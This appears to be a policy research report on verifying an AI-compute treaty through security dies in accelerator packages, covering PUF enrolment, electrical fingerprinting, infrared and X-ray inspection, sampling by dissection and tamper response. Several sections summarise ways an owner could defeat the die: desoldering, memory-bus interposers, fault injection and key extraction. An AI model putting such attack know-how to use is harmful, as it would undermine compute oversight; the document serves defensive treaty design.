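Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging and testing. In *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, a blog post for the design-software company Cadence, Samuel (2026) points out that an attacker at one of these hand-offs can leave the silicon alone and replace its firmware, keys or permanent settings. Samuel recommends verifying every transfer cryptographically. *Silicon provenance*, from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, similarly recommends using digital signatures to link design files, manufacturing records and finished chips.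 But a dishonest plant could sign a perfect record while packaging the wrong die, so inspectors would still have to watch the machine that picks up each die and places it.

Supervision would cost little compared with the hardware. At an illustrative $200,000 each, fifty inspectors would cost $10 million a year. That would buy about 330 accelerators at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for H100s. There are also few advanced packaging plants, so few sites would need supervision. Persuading the plants' owners would be harder, because a rival state's inspectors could learn trade secrets by watching the production line.

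### Enrolling dies before assembly

A PUF would let inspectors recognise a die after losing sight of it. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing differences make most cells settle the same way every time. Synopsys, which sells such circuits, says that 0.2 kilobytes of memory is enough to identify a chiplet. The check could work like this:

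1. While the die is still on its wafer, it derives a private key from its PUF and sends out the matching public key, which inspectors record.
2. The plant assembles the package.
3. The die derives the same private key again and signs a random number from the inspectors, who check the signature against the recorded public key.

This test takes well under a second and costs almost nothing, so inspectors could run it on every package. It also works on a die buried under memory or a heat spreader, because inspectors send the challenge by wire.

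However, a substitute security die could relay the challenge to the genuine one elsewhere, just as a modified compute die could. Timing the reply would probably not expose this, because a small processor may take about a millisecond to produce a signature, and the signal's round trip to a device 100 metres away would add only about a microsecond. Inspectors could test each package in their own socket in a shielded room, with no other connections. If the package still replied correctly, the genuine die would have to be somewhere inside it, where imaging or dissection might find it.

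Anyone who obtains a die's private key or raw PUF readings can program a substitute to give the same answers. The states' registers should therefore hold only public keys, which are harmless if stolen. The states should also compare their registers regularly, because adding a false entry would make a substitute die look genuine.

### Electrical fingerprints

Once inspectors know the security die is genuine, they can use it to check its surroundings. In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb had one die measure how long signals took to arrive from its neighbour through the interposer. These delays differ slightly from package to package because no two sets of wires and transistors are identical. The researchers compared 144 pairs of wires, which cancelled out most of the effects of temperature and clock noise.

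Deric and Holcomb tested 20 programmable chips in Amazon's data centres, measuring each one 100 times. When they added up the differences across all 144 pairs, two measurements of the same chip never differed by more than 124 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while measurements of different chips differed by at least 686. Warming a chip by 25 degrees slowed its signals by an average of 3.7 per cent, but a simple correction removed most of the effect on the fingerprint. They estimate that a probe touching a wire would slow its signal by about 4 per cent. They expect this to be detectable but did not test it.

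The fingerprint does not exist until the plant has assembled the package. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a patent on this technique, describes using the first measurement as the baseline for later ones. If the plant had installed the wrong neighbouring die or altered the wiring before that measurement, the baseline would include the alteration.

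*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes a test that needs no baseline. It uses a reconfigurable interposer, whose connections can be changed after manufacture. The interposer sends signals along two routes that should take equally long, then shortens the slower route step by step until its signal arrives first. The number of steps should be similar for every pair of routes, so a route with hidden circuitry would stand out. But hidden circuitry that altered every route in the same way might escape notice. The design has been tested only in simulation, and most packages still use interposers with fixed wiring.

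*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) uses the dies' shared power supply instead. One die switches a bank of inverters on and off at a series of frequencies, which makes the supply voltage ripple. Sensors on the same die measure the ripple at each frequency. The ripple depends on the impedance of everything connected to the supply, so adding a circuit to another die can change it even if that circuit is inactive.

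In tests of this method on a programmable chip with three logic dies and HBM, the first die could distinguish an encryption circuit on its neighbour from a version containing a Trojan after 500 measurements. With 1,000, it could distinguish a design that used 129 interposer wires from one that used 133. Repeated measurements of an unchanged design stayed within the normal range. The measurements required no special laboratory equipment. Making 500 of them at 50 frequencies took about 65 minutes, partly because the data connection was slow.

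These experiments do not show that the method could recognise a substitute die, because the team made its changes by reprogramming a chip and the silicon stayed the same. The method would also have to distinguish a substitution from the normal manufacturing variation between genuine packages. A small security die might not produce a measurable ripple in the power supply of an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts.

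Inspectors could compare each package with the rest of its batch, an approach that *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes for finding counterfeit chips. This could reveal a few substitutes among many genuine dies, but not a batch in which every package had the same substitute.

### Infrared imaging

Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nanometres. Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from its lowest metal layers. The images show details down to about a micrometre, enough to identify blocks of memory and logic but not the individual gates of a modern chip. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's blog bunniestudios, reports an imaging speed of seconds per square millimetre, so an 8-square-millimetre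 die would take a few minutes at most.

*Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Lets You Peer at Chips' Inner Workings* describes a modified inspection camera that costs about $180. Commercial laser-scanning instruments cost roughly a million dollars, but bunniestudios' *Name that Ware April 2026* (2026) shows that they produce clearer images.

Infrared images would expose most ready-made substitutes because their circuit blocks would be in different places. A state could instead manufacture a near-copy of the audited die with a small malicious addition. For a 22-nanometre chip, Huang estimates that an image can rule out additions larger than a couple of dozen one-bit storage elements. To catch smaller changes, he would combine imaging with a scan test, which loads patterns into the chip's registers and checks the results. The addition could fake the right results, but the extra circuitry needed might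 be large enough to appear in the image.

This combination would require the factory-test circuits to stay enabled until after assembly, so the designers would have to prevent those circuits from accessing the PUF. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a 22-nanometre security chip that Huang designed to be compatible with infrared inspection, and a security die could use the same approach.

The security die's position determines whether a camera can see it. If the die is mounted face down, either beside the compute die or on top of it, its back is exposed until the plant attaches the heat spreader. Because a security die beside the compute die uses little power, designers might leave an opening above it for later inspections. A die beneath HBM would be under as many as 16 memory dies, whose metal layers reflect infrared light. The compute die would hide an active interposer or a die bonded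 underneath it. In these positions, inspectors would have to photograph the security die before the plant added the next layer and keep it in sight until that layer was attached.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through a stack of dies, but ordinary X-ray images show little of the circuits inside. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial X-ray tomography tools, which build three-dimensional images, typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. That should be enough to check solder bumps 30 or 40 micrometres apart and whether the security die is attached. The paper's laboratory instrument resolved circuit features 160 nanometres wide. With an older detector, scanning the same small region took about 240 hours.

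Ptychography produces much finer images. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a detector records how the sample scatters the X-rays at each step. Software combines these patterns into an image. The method needs very bright X-rays, which usually come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine the size of a large building.

The sharpest X-ray images of chips come from pieces too small to resemble a working accelerator. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images with a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the researchers first cut out a piece of chip less than 5 micrometres across. They have also imaged a flat chip made with a 16-nanometre process, without cutting out a small piece, by passing the beam through it at an angle. The resolution was 18.9 nanometres. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale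 imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 2,000 scans of a 16-nanometre chip as its reference and tested whether machine learning could reduce the number needed. Inspectors would need to make sure that such software did not replace an unexpected circuit with one that looked more typical.

Two experiments show that the technique is spreading. *BeST* (2026) used a German synchrotron to image part of a 40-nanometre microcontroller in cubes 8.8 nanometres wide, but the researchers had to expose the die first. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres at HEPS, a synchrotron near Beijing, though on a test pattern rather than a chip. China and Western countries could therefore each examine samples at their own facilities.

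Speed is the main obstacle. Huang's blog gives a figure of about three hours for 20 cubic micrometres. If the circuits and wiring of an 8-square-millimetre die were 5 micrometres thick, imaging all of them at that rate would take almost 700 years. Coarser imaging would be much faster, but for now ptychography is better suited to examining a few suspicious spots than to checking whole dies.

The term "non-destructive" can also be misleading for X-ray methods. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) uses it to mean that researchers can repeat the measurement on the same sample, even though preparing the sample stops the chip from working.

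### Opening random packages

Inspectors can get the clearest view of the security die and its wiring by taking packages apart. If a fraction *p* of packages contain a substitute die, and inspectors recognise a substitute with probability *r* when they open its package, the chance of finding at least one in *n* packages is 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*. The table shows how many packages they must open for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and what those accelerators would cost at $30,000 each.

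| Packages with a substitute | Chance of recognising one | Packages to open | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | $9 million |
| 1% | 70% | 430 | $13 million |
| 1% | 50% | 600 | $18 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| 0.1% | 70% | 4,300 | $129 million |
| 0.1% | 50% | 6,000 | $180 million |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of packages, so sampling is relatively cheap for a large fleet. Destroying 3,000 accelerators out of a million would add 0.3 per cent to the cost of the hardware. But if 0.1 per cent of the million were uncontrolled, that would be 1,000 accelerators. At 10^16 operations per second each, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. The states should therefore choose the sample size based on the number of uncontrolled accelerators that would be dangerous, rather than their percentage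 of the fleet.

The table also assumes that each opened substitute gives inspectors an independent chance to recognise it, but a cheating state would probably use the same substitute every time. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the inspection method cannot recognise that design, the chance of detection cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many packages the inspectors open. Using a different method on some of the samples would then help more than opening thousands of extra packages.

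Examining the samples takes time as well. *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) reports an estimate by the chip-security researcher Mark Tehranipoor that imaging a thinned chip from behind and comparing it with its layout takes about 30 hours, with a goal of 10. At 30 hours each, 300 dies would take one microscope about a year. At the slower rate in the 2023 imaging study, 300 security dies of 8 square millimetres would take about ten years. Inspectors could save time by taking quick infrared images of every opened die and using an electron microscope on only some of them.

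False alarms would be a diplomatic problem. If inspectors wrongly flagged one genuine die in 1,000, they could expect about three false alarms in a sample of 3,000. If 0.1 per cent of packages contained a substitute die, they could expect about the same number of real substitutes in the sample. Dissection destroys the evidence, so the accused state might be unable to repeat the test. Both sides should therefore watch the dissection and keep the images and remains.

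Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of preliminary workshop notes, suggests how to organise such a programme. The manufacturer registers every chip, a public source of random numbers determines which ones are sampled, and whistleblowers can nominate others. The manufacturer also adds altered chips to test the inspectors. If inspectors found all 30 planted substitutes, they could be 95 per cent confident of recognising at least 90 per cent of similar substitutes, but the test would provide little evidence about whether they could recognise better disguised ones.

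The notes also raise the problem of linking a dissected chip to its identity, since the chip can't sign anything once it has been taken apart. Before dissection, the die could answer a final challenge in front of both sides, who would then keep the package in sight until they opened it.

Inspectors could get cheaper samples from packages that failed their final test. A plant that installs a substitute die during assembly does not yet know whether the package will fail, so failed packages would be a fairly random sample if inspectors supervised the test. Without supervision, the plant could fail only packages with genuine dies.

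### Checking the connections

A genuine security die in the right place may still be wired so that it has no effect. Inspectors could run a known job on each finished accelerator and compare it with the die's record. If the die is supposed to block traffic, they could trigger the block and confirm that the traffic stops. These tests would reveal if the plant had disconnected the die, but a compute die designed to evade monitoring could send traffic through the security die during the test and through a hidden route afterwards.

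Inspectors who open a package should trace the interposer's wiring as well as examine the die, because the wiring could bypass the die. A bypass carrying all of an HBM4 stack's data would need to replace up to 2,048 connections, which would be hard to miss, but a slow bypass might need only one or two wires.

The approved design affects how hard this check is. If all traffic has to pass through the security die, any direct wire between the two sides is suspicious. If the die only monitors traffic through side connections, the direct wires are part of the design, and inspectors have to confirm that every side connection is intact.

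## Could the owner remove, replace or disable the die?

After delivery, the owner can work on an accelerator in private for years. A state can buy spare packages to practise on, and may have the same laboratory instruments that chipmakers use to find faults. The table lists the main kinds of attack. There are no good published success rates for attacks on accelerator packages, so the yield column is a rough judgement of how often the accelerator would still work after each attack.

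| Attack | Access and equipment | Likely yield | Traces | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a soldered die or move it elsewhere | Opened package; specialist repair tools | Moderate | Disturbed solder and resin | An accelerator that cannot run without the die |
| Separate a hybrid-bonded die | Opened package; chip laboratory | Very low | Severe damage | The bond itself |
| Read or alter links on the circuit board | Board only; under $1,000 in one case | High | Few | Strong encryption, or links inside the package |
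| Read or alter links inside the package | Opened package; microscopic probes or a focused ion beam | Low | Cuts, holes or added metal | Buried wires and authenticated messages |
| Disturb the power or clock | Board only; inexpensive electronics | High | Often none | Separate regulator, sensors and repeated checks |
| Disturb circuits with a laser | Exposed silicon; laser laboratory | Moderate | Removed lid or thinned silicon | Light sensors, or a position beneath other dies |
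| Extract a key with probes | Exposed silicon; chip laboratory | Low | Damage to the die | A different key in every die |
| Spy from a neighbouring die | Control of that die; no tools | High | None | Cryptography that does not leak through power use |

### Memory recovered from finished packages

The best-known reports of dies being removed from finished packages concern high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of separate HBM stacks to China, but companies could still export a chip packaged with HBM if the chip's performance was below a limit. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported a way around the rule, in which the distributor CoAsia supplied Samsung memory to the design company Faraday, and Faraday had another firm package it with a cheap logic die. Chinese companies could then melt the solder and recover the memory.

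A later SemiAnalysis article called these "GPU packages", but the original analysis does not describe working accelerators. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls them non-functional chips.

Patel and colleagues inferred that the packages were designed to come apart. They thought the packager used very weak, low-temperature solder, but they did not report taking a package apart. They pointed to a surge in CoAsia's revenue after the controls began. By September 2025, revenue had returned to normal, and SemiAnalysis believed that this trade had stopped.

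Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights found older HBM in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. That memory could have come from dismantled packages or from the stockpile China had built up. Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

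If the SemiAnalysis account is correct, a packager can solder memory so that it survives removal. Manufacturers normally fill the gaps between soldered dies with a hard resin that does not melt with the solder, which makes removal slower and riskier. Under a treaty, the packager should be trying to prevent removal, so inspectors at the packaging plant would need to check the solder and resin as well as the dies.

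Heat would not release a hybrid-bonded die, because its copper joints melt at more than 1,000 degrees Celsius and the circuits would fail long before that. There is little public evidence from attempts to pry such dies apart. Current HBM lacks this protection against heat. SemiAnalysis reports that memory makers postponed hybrid bonding after the industry allowed taller stacks, which left room for solder bumps.

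### Replacing the die or moving it

If the die carries memory or network traffic, an owner who removes it has to install a replacement that passes the traffic on. The replacement could leave out the monitoring, but it could not sign reports without the original die's key.

The owner could move the genuine die to a test rig, feed it false signals and submit the reports it signs. A key derived from a physical unclonable function (PUF) would not prevent this, because the PUF moves with the die. A fingerprint of the wires between the dies might reveal the move, since the wires in the rig would have slightly different delays. Inspectors would need to repeat that measurement during the accelerator's life.

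Ordinary purchasing checks can miss many substitute parts. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) cites a 2012 US Senate investigation into military equipment that found more than 1,800 suspected cases of fake parts, some in fighter jet computers. A security die would be harder to counterfeit than most such parts because inspectors could require it to authenticate itself.

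### Attacks on exposed memory connections

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on server memory, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three used a device placed on the connection between a processor and its memory modules. The first two worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025).

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for reading a server's memory traffic for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The traffic was encrypted, but a weakness in the encryption let the team recover an attestation key from an Intel server that still had fully trusted status. With that key, they could sign false reports about what a machine was running. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with evidence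 from a different computer, while their own work ran without protection.

Intel responded that its protections do not cover this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now check that a server is in a secure data centre before trusting it. This check would not help under a treaty, because the data centre's operator is the party under inspection.

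### How much the package protects its links

Moving the links into the package would prevent this attack, because there would be no socket for the device. An attacker would instead have to open the package and reach joints a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, often underneath a die. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined the security of Nvidia's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and treated such attacks as out of scope. They consider them technically challenging and likely to damage the silicon permanently. But they did not test this, and a state could afford to ruin many packages while learning how to do it.

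The physical barrier matters because the data behind it may not be encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100's HBM is unprotected and that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, introduces memory encryption. But *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations control access to HBM without encrypting its contents, because encryption would slow every memory access too much. The earlier paper could not test Blackwell's protections, so treaty designers should assume that anyone who reaches the wires can read the memory.

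The package offers no protection against a malicious die inside it. *2.5D Root of Trust* warns that such a die could read, forge, alter or divert other dies' messages, or secretly relay messages between two dies that are supposed to be communicating directly. It could also spy on the security die without intercepting its messages. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) notes that earlier chiplet security research had identified this threat but had not explicitly demonstrated one die spying on another in the same package. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that their method for checking neighbouring dies through the power supply might also be used to attack those dies.

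### Faults and stolen keys

In fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error they can exploit, such as accepting unauthorised firmware. They can do this by disturbing the power supply or clock, or by using a laser. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* gives the example of the PlayStation 3 games console, on which attackers used fault injection to bypass encryption and reach protected content.

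Voltage and clock faults usually leave the package intact, so an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 worked and the attacker made one per second, the chance of success would reach 95 per cent in a little over eight hours. If the security die locked itself after its sensors detected 100 suspicious disturbances, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The designers would have to set those sensors carefully, because the normal voltage dips of a busy accelerator could otherwise lock an honest owner's die.

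Laser attacks and infrared imaging both need a clear view of the silicon, so both would be much harder on a die under HBM than on one beside the compute die.

Extracting a key usually requires more direct access. A key stored permanently on a chip may be readable with imaging equipment even when the power is off. A PUF avoids this by recreating the key only when the die needs it. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the key then passes through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it with a microscopic probe or a laser. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that an attacker would have to destroy the PUF before reaching those circuits.

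If every die had a different key, a stolen key would let the owner falsify reports for only one accelerator. Inspectors might notice if reports under the same identity came from two places or showed more work than one accelerator can do.

### The cost of altering an accelerator

The cost of each working altered accelerator is the sum of the package price and the rework cost, divided by the fraction of packages that survive. If a package costs $30,000, rework costs $2,000 and 80 per cent survive, each working altered accelerator costs $32,000 ÷ 0.8 = $40,000. Destroyed packages account for $7,500 of the $10,000 increase over the package price, and rework accounts for $2,500.

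| Packages that survive | Cost per working accelerator | Packages destroyed to get 10,000 working ones |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $33,700 | 530 |
| 80% | $40,000 | 2,500 |
| 50% | $64,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% | $160,000 | 40,000 |
| 5% | $640,000 | 190,000 |

Yield affects the cost much more than the price of the rework does. Doubling that price to $4,000 would raise the cost at 80 per cent yield from $40,000 to $42,500, but halving the yield would raise it to $80,000. A package designer therefore gains more by making removal destructive than by making it slow.

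The $2,000 figure is similar to what repair shops charge. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes a firm that repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips per month for $1,400 to $2,800 each. These repairs include replacing broken parts and fixing memory faults. The article does not report anyone removing dies from packages, which could cost much more.

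Cost alone would probably not deter a state. According to BNN Bloomberg, a server with eight of Nvidia's restricted B200 accelerators costs more than 3 million yuan in China, or about $52,000 per accelerator. The B200 is more powerful than the accelerator in the example, but its price suggests that buyers would pay a large premium for hardware they cannot otherwise get. Yields below about 20 per cent would be a more serious obstacle.

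### Altering a few devices or thousands

A state that breaks a treaty covertly has to avoid detection as well as consider cost and speed, which are the only constraints on a state that breaks it openly. Suppose a covert state has a million accelerators, each capable of 10^16 operations per second, and inspectors examine 3,000 at random, with a 70 per cent chance of recognising each altered one they examine. The table assumes that altered accelerators run at full speed and that 80 per cent of packages survive the rework.

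| Altered accelerators | Time to complete a run of 10^26 operations | Chance that inspectors find at least one | Packages destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 years | 2% | 2 or 3 |
| 100 | 3 years | 19% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 88% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 12 days | Almost 100% | 2,500 |

The owner could alter 100 accelerators with a fairly low risk of detection, but could not do much large-scale training with them. Altering enough accelerators to finish a large training run quickly would be hard to hide from inspectors, unless their methods always missed that kind of alteration.

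The owner might try to keep altered accelerators out of the sample by reporting them as broken. BNN Bloomberg reports that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a fleet of a million would have 200,000 to 500,000 failures per year. The 12,500 packages needed to produce 10,000 altered accelerators would be only about 3 to 6 per cent of those failures. Inspectors should therefore require the owner to hand over every failed package, including the remains of any it says it scrapped.

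A large operation would also involve many people. If each package took a technician one day, 12,500 packages would keep 50 technicians busy for a year. Petrie and Aarne compare cheating by companies to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which involved dozens of employees. A state could use far more people, but each additional person would make a leak more likely.

These calculations apply only if the owner has to alter each accelerator physically. If a few dissected dies revealed a firmware flaw, or a secret shared by every die, the owner might be able to attack the whole fleet with software. The owner would destroy few packages, and inspectors would find no disturbed solder. Such a flaw is probably a greater danger to a treaty than skilled rework, so the dies should share no secrets, and both states should be able to fix firmware flaws quickly.

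### Tamper response

A tamper-responsive design could detect an intrusion with a winding conductor that runs through the walls of an enclosure, as Petrie and Aarne describe. Drilling or cutting the wall changes the conductor's electrical properties, which triggers the response. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by defeating only one.

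The enclosure could also serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF). The device would derive its key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Damage to the mesh would change the key, so the device could no longer sign valid reports. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the PUF with active sensors.

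In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device had been broken. Their enclosures protect cryptographic processors and would be difficult to adapt to accelerators, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An accelerator's enclosure could include a very thin layer between the chip and its cooler, or it could surround both and pass the heat out through a heat exchanger.

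A small enclosure around the security die alone would avoid most of the heat problem. It would protect the die's key, but not the compute die or the links between the two dies.

Larger enclosures make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. If each package had its own enclosure, technicians could still replace the fans, cables and circuit boards around it.

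False alarms could be expensive if the response to tampering destroyed the accelerator. If one accelerator in 10,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, a fleet of a million would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million. A cooling failure that set off the temperature sensors throughout a data centre with 100,000 accelerators could destroy $3 billion worth of hardware. Erasing the key instead would do less damage, because inspectors could examine the package and certify a new key. Erasure would still be enough for verification, since an accelerator without a valid key would be easy to notice.

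### Sabotage through the security die

A rival could also trigger the tamper response on purpose. A separate tamper response, as in the flexHEG design, would make this harder remotely, but Petrie and Aarne note that a planted backdoor could activate on a timer, without an outside signal. The owner could check for this by running sample dies with their clocks set years ahead. That might reveal a simple timer, but not a backdoor activated by a secret message.

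The damage a compromised die could do depends on its connections. A die that only receives copies of signals cannot block the accelerator's traffic, though it might still disrupt the power supply. A die that carries all memory or network traffic is harder to bypass, but a saboteur could use it to stop the accelerator or corrupt its data.

Corrupted data could be harder to notice than a shutdown, because small errors might ruin a training run without an obvious cause. *2.5D Root of Trust* proposes error-detecting codes to protect shared memory against malicious changes. To detect changes made by the security die, a compute die could similarly attach a code, computed with a secret key, to each block of data it sends out and check the code when the data returns. The codes would add to memory traffic and would not prevent the security die from blocking the data.

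If the states only need verification, they can avoid much of this risk by designing the die so that it cannot stop the accelerator and responds to tampering only by erasing its keys. A compromised die could then interrupt the evidence of compliance, and perhaps cause a diplomatic crisis, but the owner's accelerators would keep running. If the die must also enforce the agreement, the owner would have to accept some risk of a hostile shutdown. The owner could limit the damage by keeping spare accelerators switched off and using security dies from more than one factory, so that a single backdoor would be less likely to disable its whole fleet.

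## What do defence microelectronics programmes show?

The US Department of Defense has spent more than twenty years trying to get trustworthy chips from an industry it does not control. It has combined government dies with commercial ones in a single package, and it has funded a tiny security die that fits inside another company's package. But none of its main published programmes used a trusted die to supervise an untrusted processor beside it, which is what a treaty would require.

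### Trusted factories

The US government made some of its own chips at a factory in Fort Meade, Maryland, until 2006, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013). In 2004, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency started the Trusted Foundry Program, which bought access to a commercial factory instead. An advanced factory now costs several billion dollars.

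According to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress, IBM was the only US-based company that could supply the most advanced chips the US Department of Defense needed, so the department gave it a sole-source contract. From 2006, the department also accredited companies that worked with older manufacturing processes. It assessed each supplier's people and procedures, and required security clearances for staff and buildings. By August 2014 it had accredited 64 suppliers, but industry officials reported that customers made little use of any except IBM.

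The scheme did enter regular use. According to a 2016 volume from the National Academies Press, there were 72 accredited suppliers, and custom military chips had to come from one of them. A Department of Defense budget document lists $33.7 million for the scheme in fiscal year 2014 and $27.2 million in 2015.

Its weakness was its dependence on one company. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. Mak found no near-term alternative, although an advisory panel had called for urgent action ten years earlier. The department eventually accredited the new owner. A treaty that relied on a single approved factory could face the same problem, and the two states might disagree about whether to trust a new owner.

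The department has also explored using measurements instead of trusting the factory. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* describes collecting and analysing data at every step of a chip's design and production. The department was trying this with a commercial factory on a chip for military GPS receivers. Measurements suit a treaty better than security clearances, because a state has little reason to accept a rival's clearances but could examine its production data. Inspectors would still need their own instruments, since a dishonest factory could falsify the data.

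This work is now part of a much larger effort to secure access to advanced chips. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* lists a budget request of $512.2 million for fiscal year 2026.

### Split manufacture and chip inspection

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had a programme that aimed to use foreign chip factories without having to trust them. Polla's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* presented the programme to potential contractors in July 2011. IARPA says the goal was to develop and demonstrate split manufacture, in which one factory makes a chip's transistors and another adds the wiring. According to CIO's *US intelligence group wants to change the way chips are made* (2011), the first factory would be offshore, and only the second would have to be trusted.

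Manufacturing can be divided this way because the transistors and the finest wires need the most advanced equipment, while an older factory can add the coarser upper layers. Four years after the programme began, Mak said alternative manufacturing methods were still being researched and had their own risks and limitations.

*2.5D Root of Trust* extends the idea to packages that combine trusted and untrusted silicon. Untrusted factories would make the chiplets and a trusted factory would make the interposer that connects them, so the chiplet makers would never learn how the whole system fits together. However, this protection depends partly on hiding wiring that treaty inspectors would need to trace.

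The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's main agency for high-risk research, concentrated on checking finished chips. Its TRUST programme sought measurable ways to test chips that untrusted companies had designed and made. A related programme, IRIS (unrelated to Huang's infrared method of the same name), developed ways to image a chip without destroying it and work out what its circuits do. According to a DARPA budget document, the Navy and the Air Force Research Laboratory received the IRIS technology for detecting counterfeits. The inspection tools therefore have a clearer record of reaching users than split manufacture does.

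### SHIELD, a security die the size of a dust speck

SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) is the closest physical precedent for a security die. DARPA asked for proposals in February 2014. The programme targeted counterfeiters who take used chips from discarded equipment, relabel them and sell them as new. According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, it aimed to make this too complex and slow to be profitable.

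Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) reports initial contracts of $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million for Draper. Edwards's *Northrop Gets DARPA Contract Modification for Counterfeit IC Detection Microchip* reports that an extension raised Northrop's contract to as much as $19.6 million. With that extension, the three contracts total up to about $30 million.

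The programme's "dielets" were squares of silicon 100 micrometres wide. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes SRI's version, which was 30 micrometres thick and made with TSMC's 28-nanometre process. Northrop's was 20 micrometres thick and used a 14-nanometre process, according to *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"*. The security chiplet that Intel plans has the same area as about 800 dielets. A dielet could have up to 100,000 transistors, less than a hundredth of the rough estimate for OpenTitan's chip.

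Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, explain how SRI's dielet worked:

1. While the dielet was still on its wafer, the maker gave it a 64-bit identity number and a secret 256-bit key, and stored copies on a server.
2. An assembler placed the dielet in a small recess in the host chip's package.
3. To check the chip, a user held a reader against the package. The reader's radio waves powered the dielet, which had no battery and received them through two antennas on its own surface.
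4. The server sent a challenge through the reader. The dielet used its key and an AES encryption circuit to produce a reply, and the server checked the reply with its own copy of the key.

The exchange took one or two seconds. SRI demonstrated it with a dielet inside the package of a Xilinx FPGA. This shows that a separate security die can fit inside another company's package, but the dielet communicated only by radio. It could not observe what the FPGA was doing, and the FPGA could run without it.

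The dielet also had to sense tampering while it had no power between scans. DARPA specified passive sensors that would record attempts to image the chip, desolder it or open its package. An intrusion had to leave a lasting change that a later scan could read. The dielet was also designed to be fragile so that nobody could remove it intact and put it in a fake. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, the programme's manager, Serge Leef, said that removal would either destroy the dielet or set off its sensors.

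Passive sensors could be useful for accelerators in storage or transit, when active sensors would need a battery. But a metal heat spreader would block the reader's radio waves, so a radio-powered dielet would have to sit outside it, where a light sensor could not detect that someone had lifted the spreader. Designers could instead wire passive sensors to the security die, which could read them when the accelerator next started.

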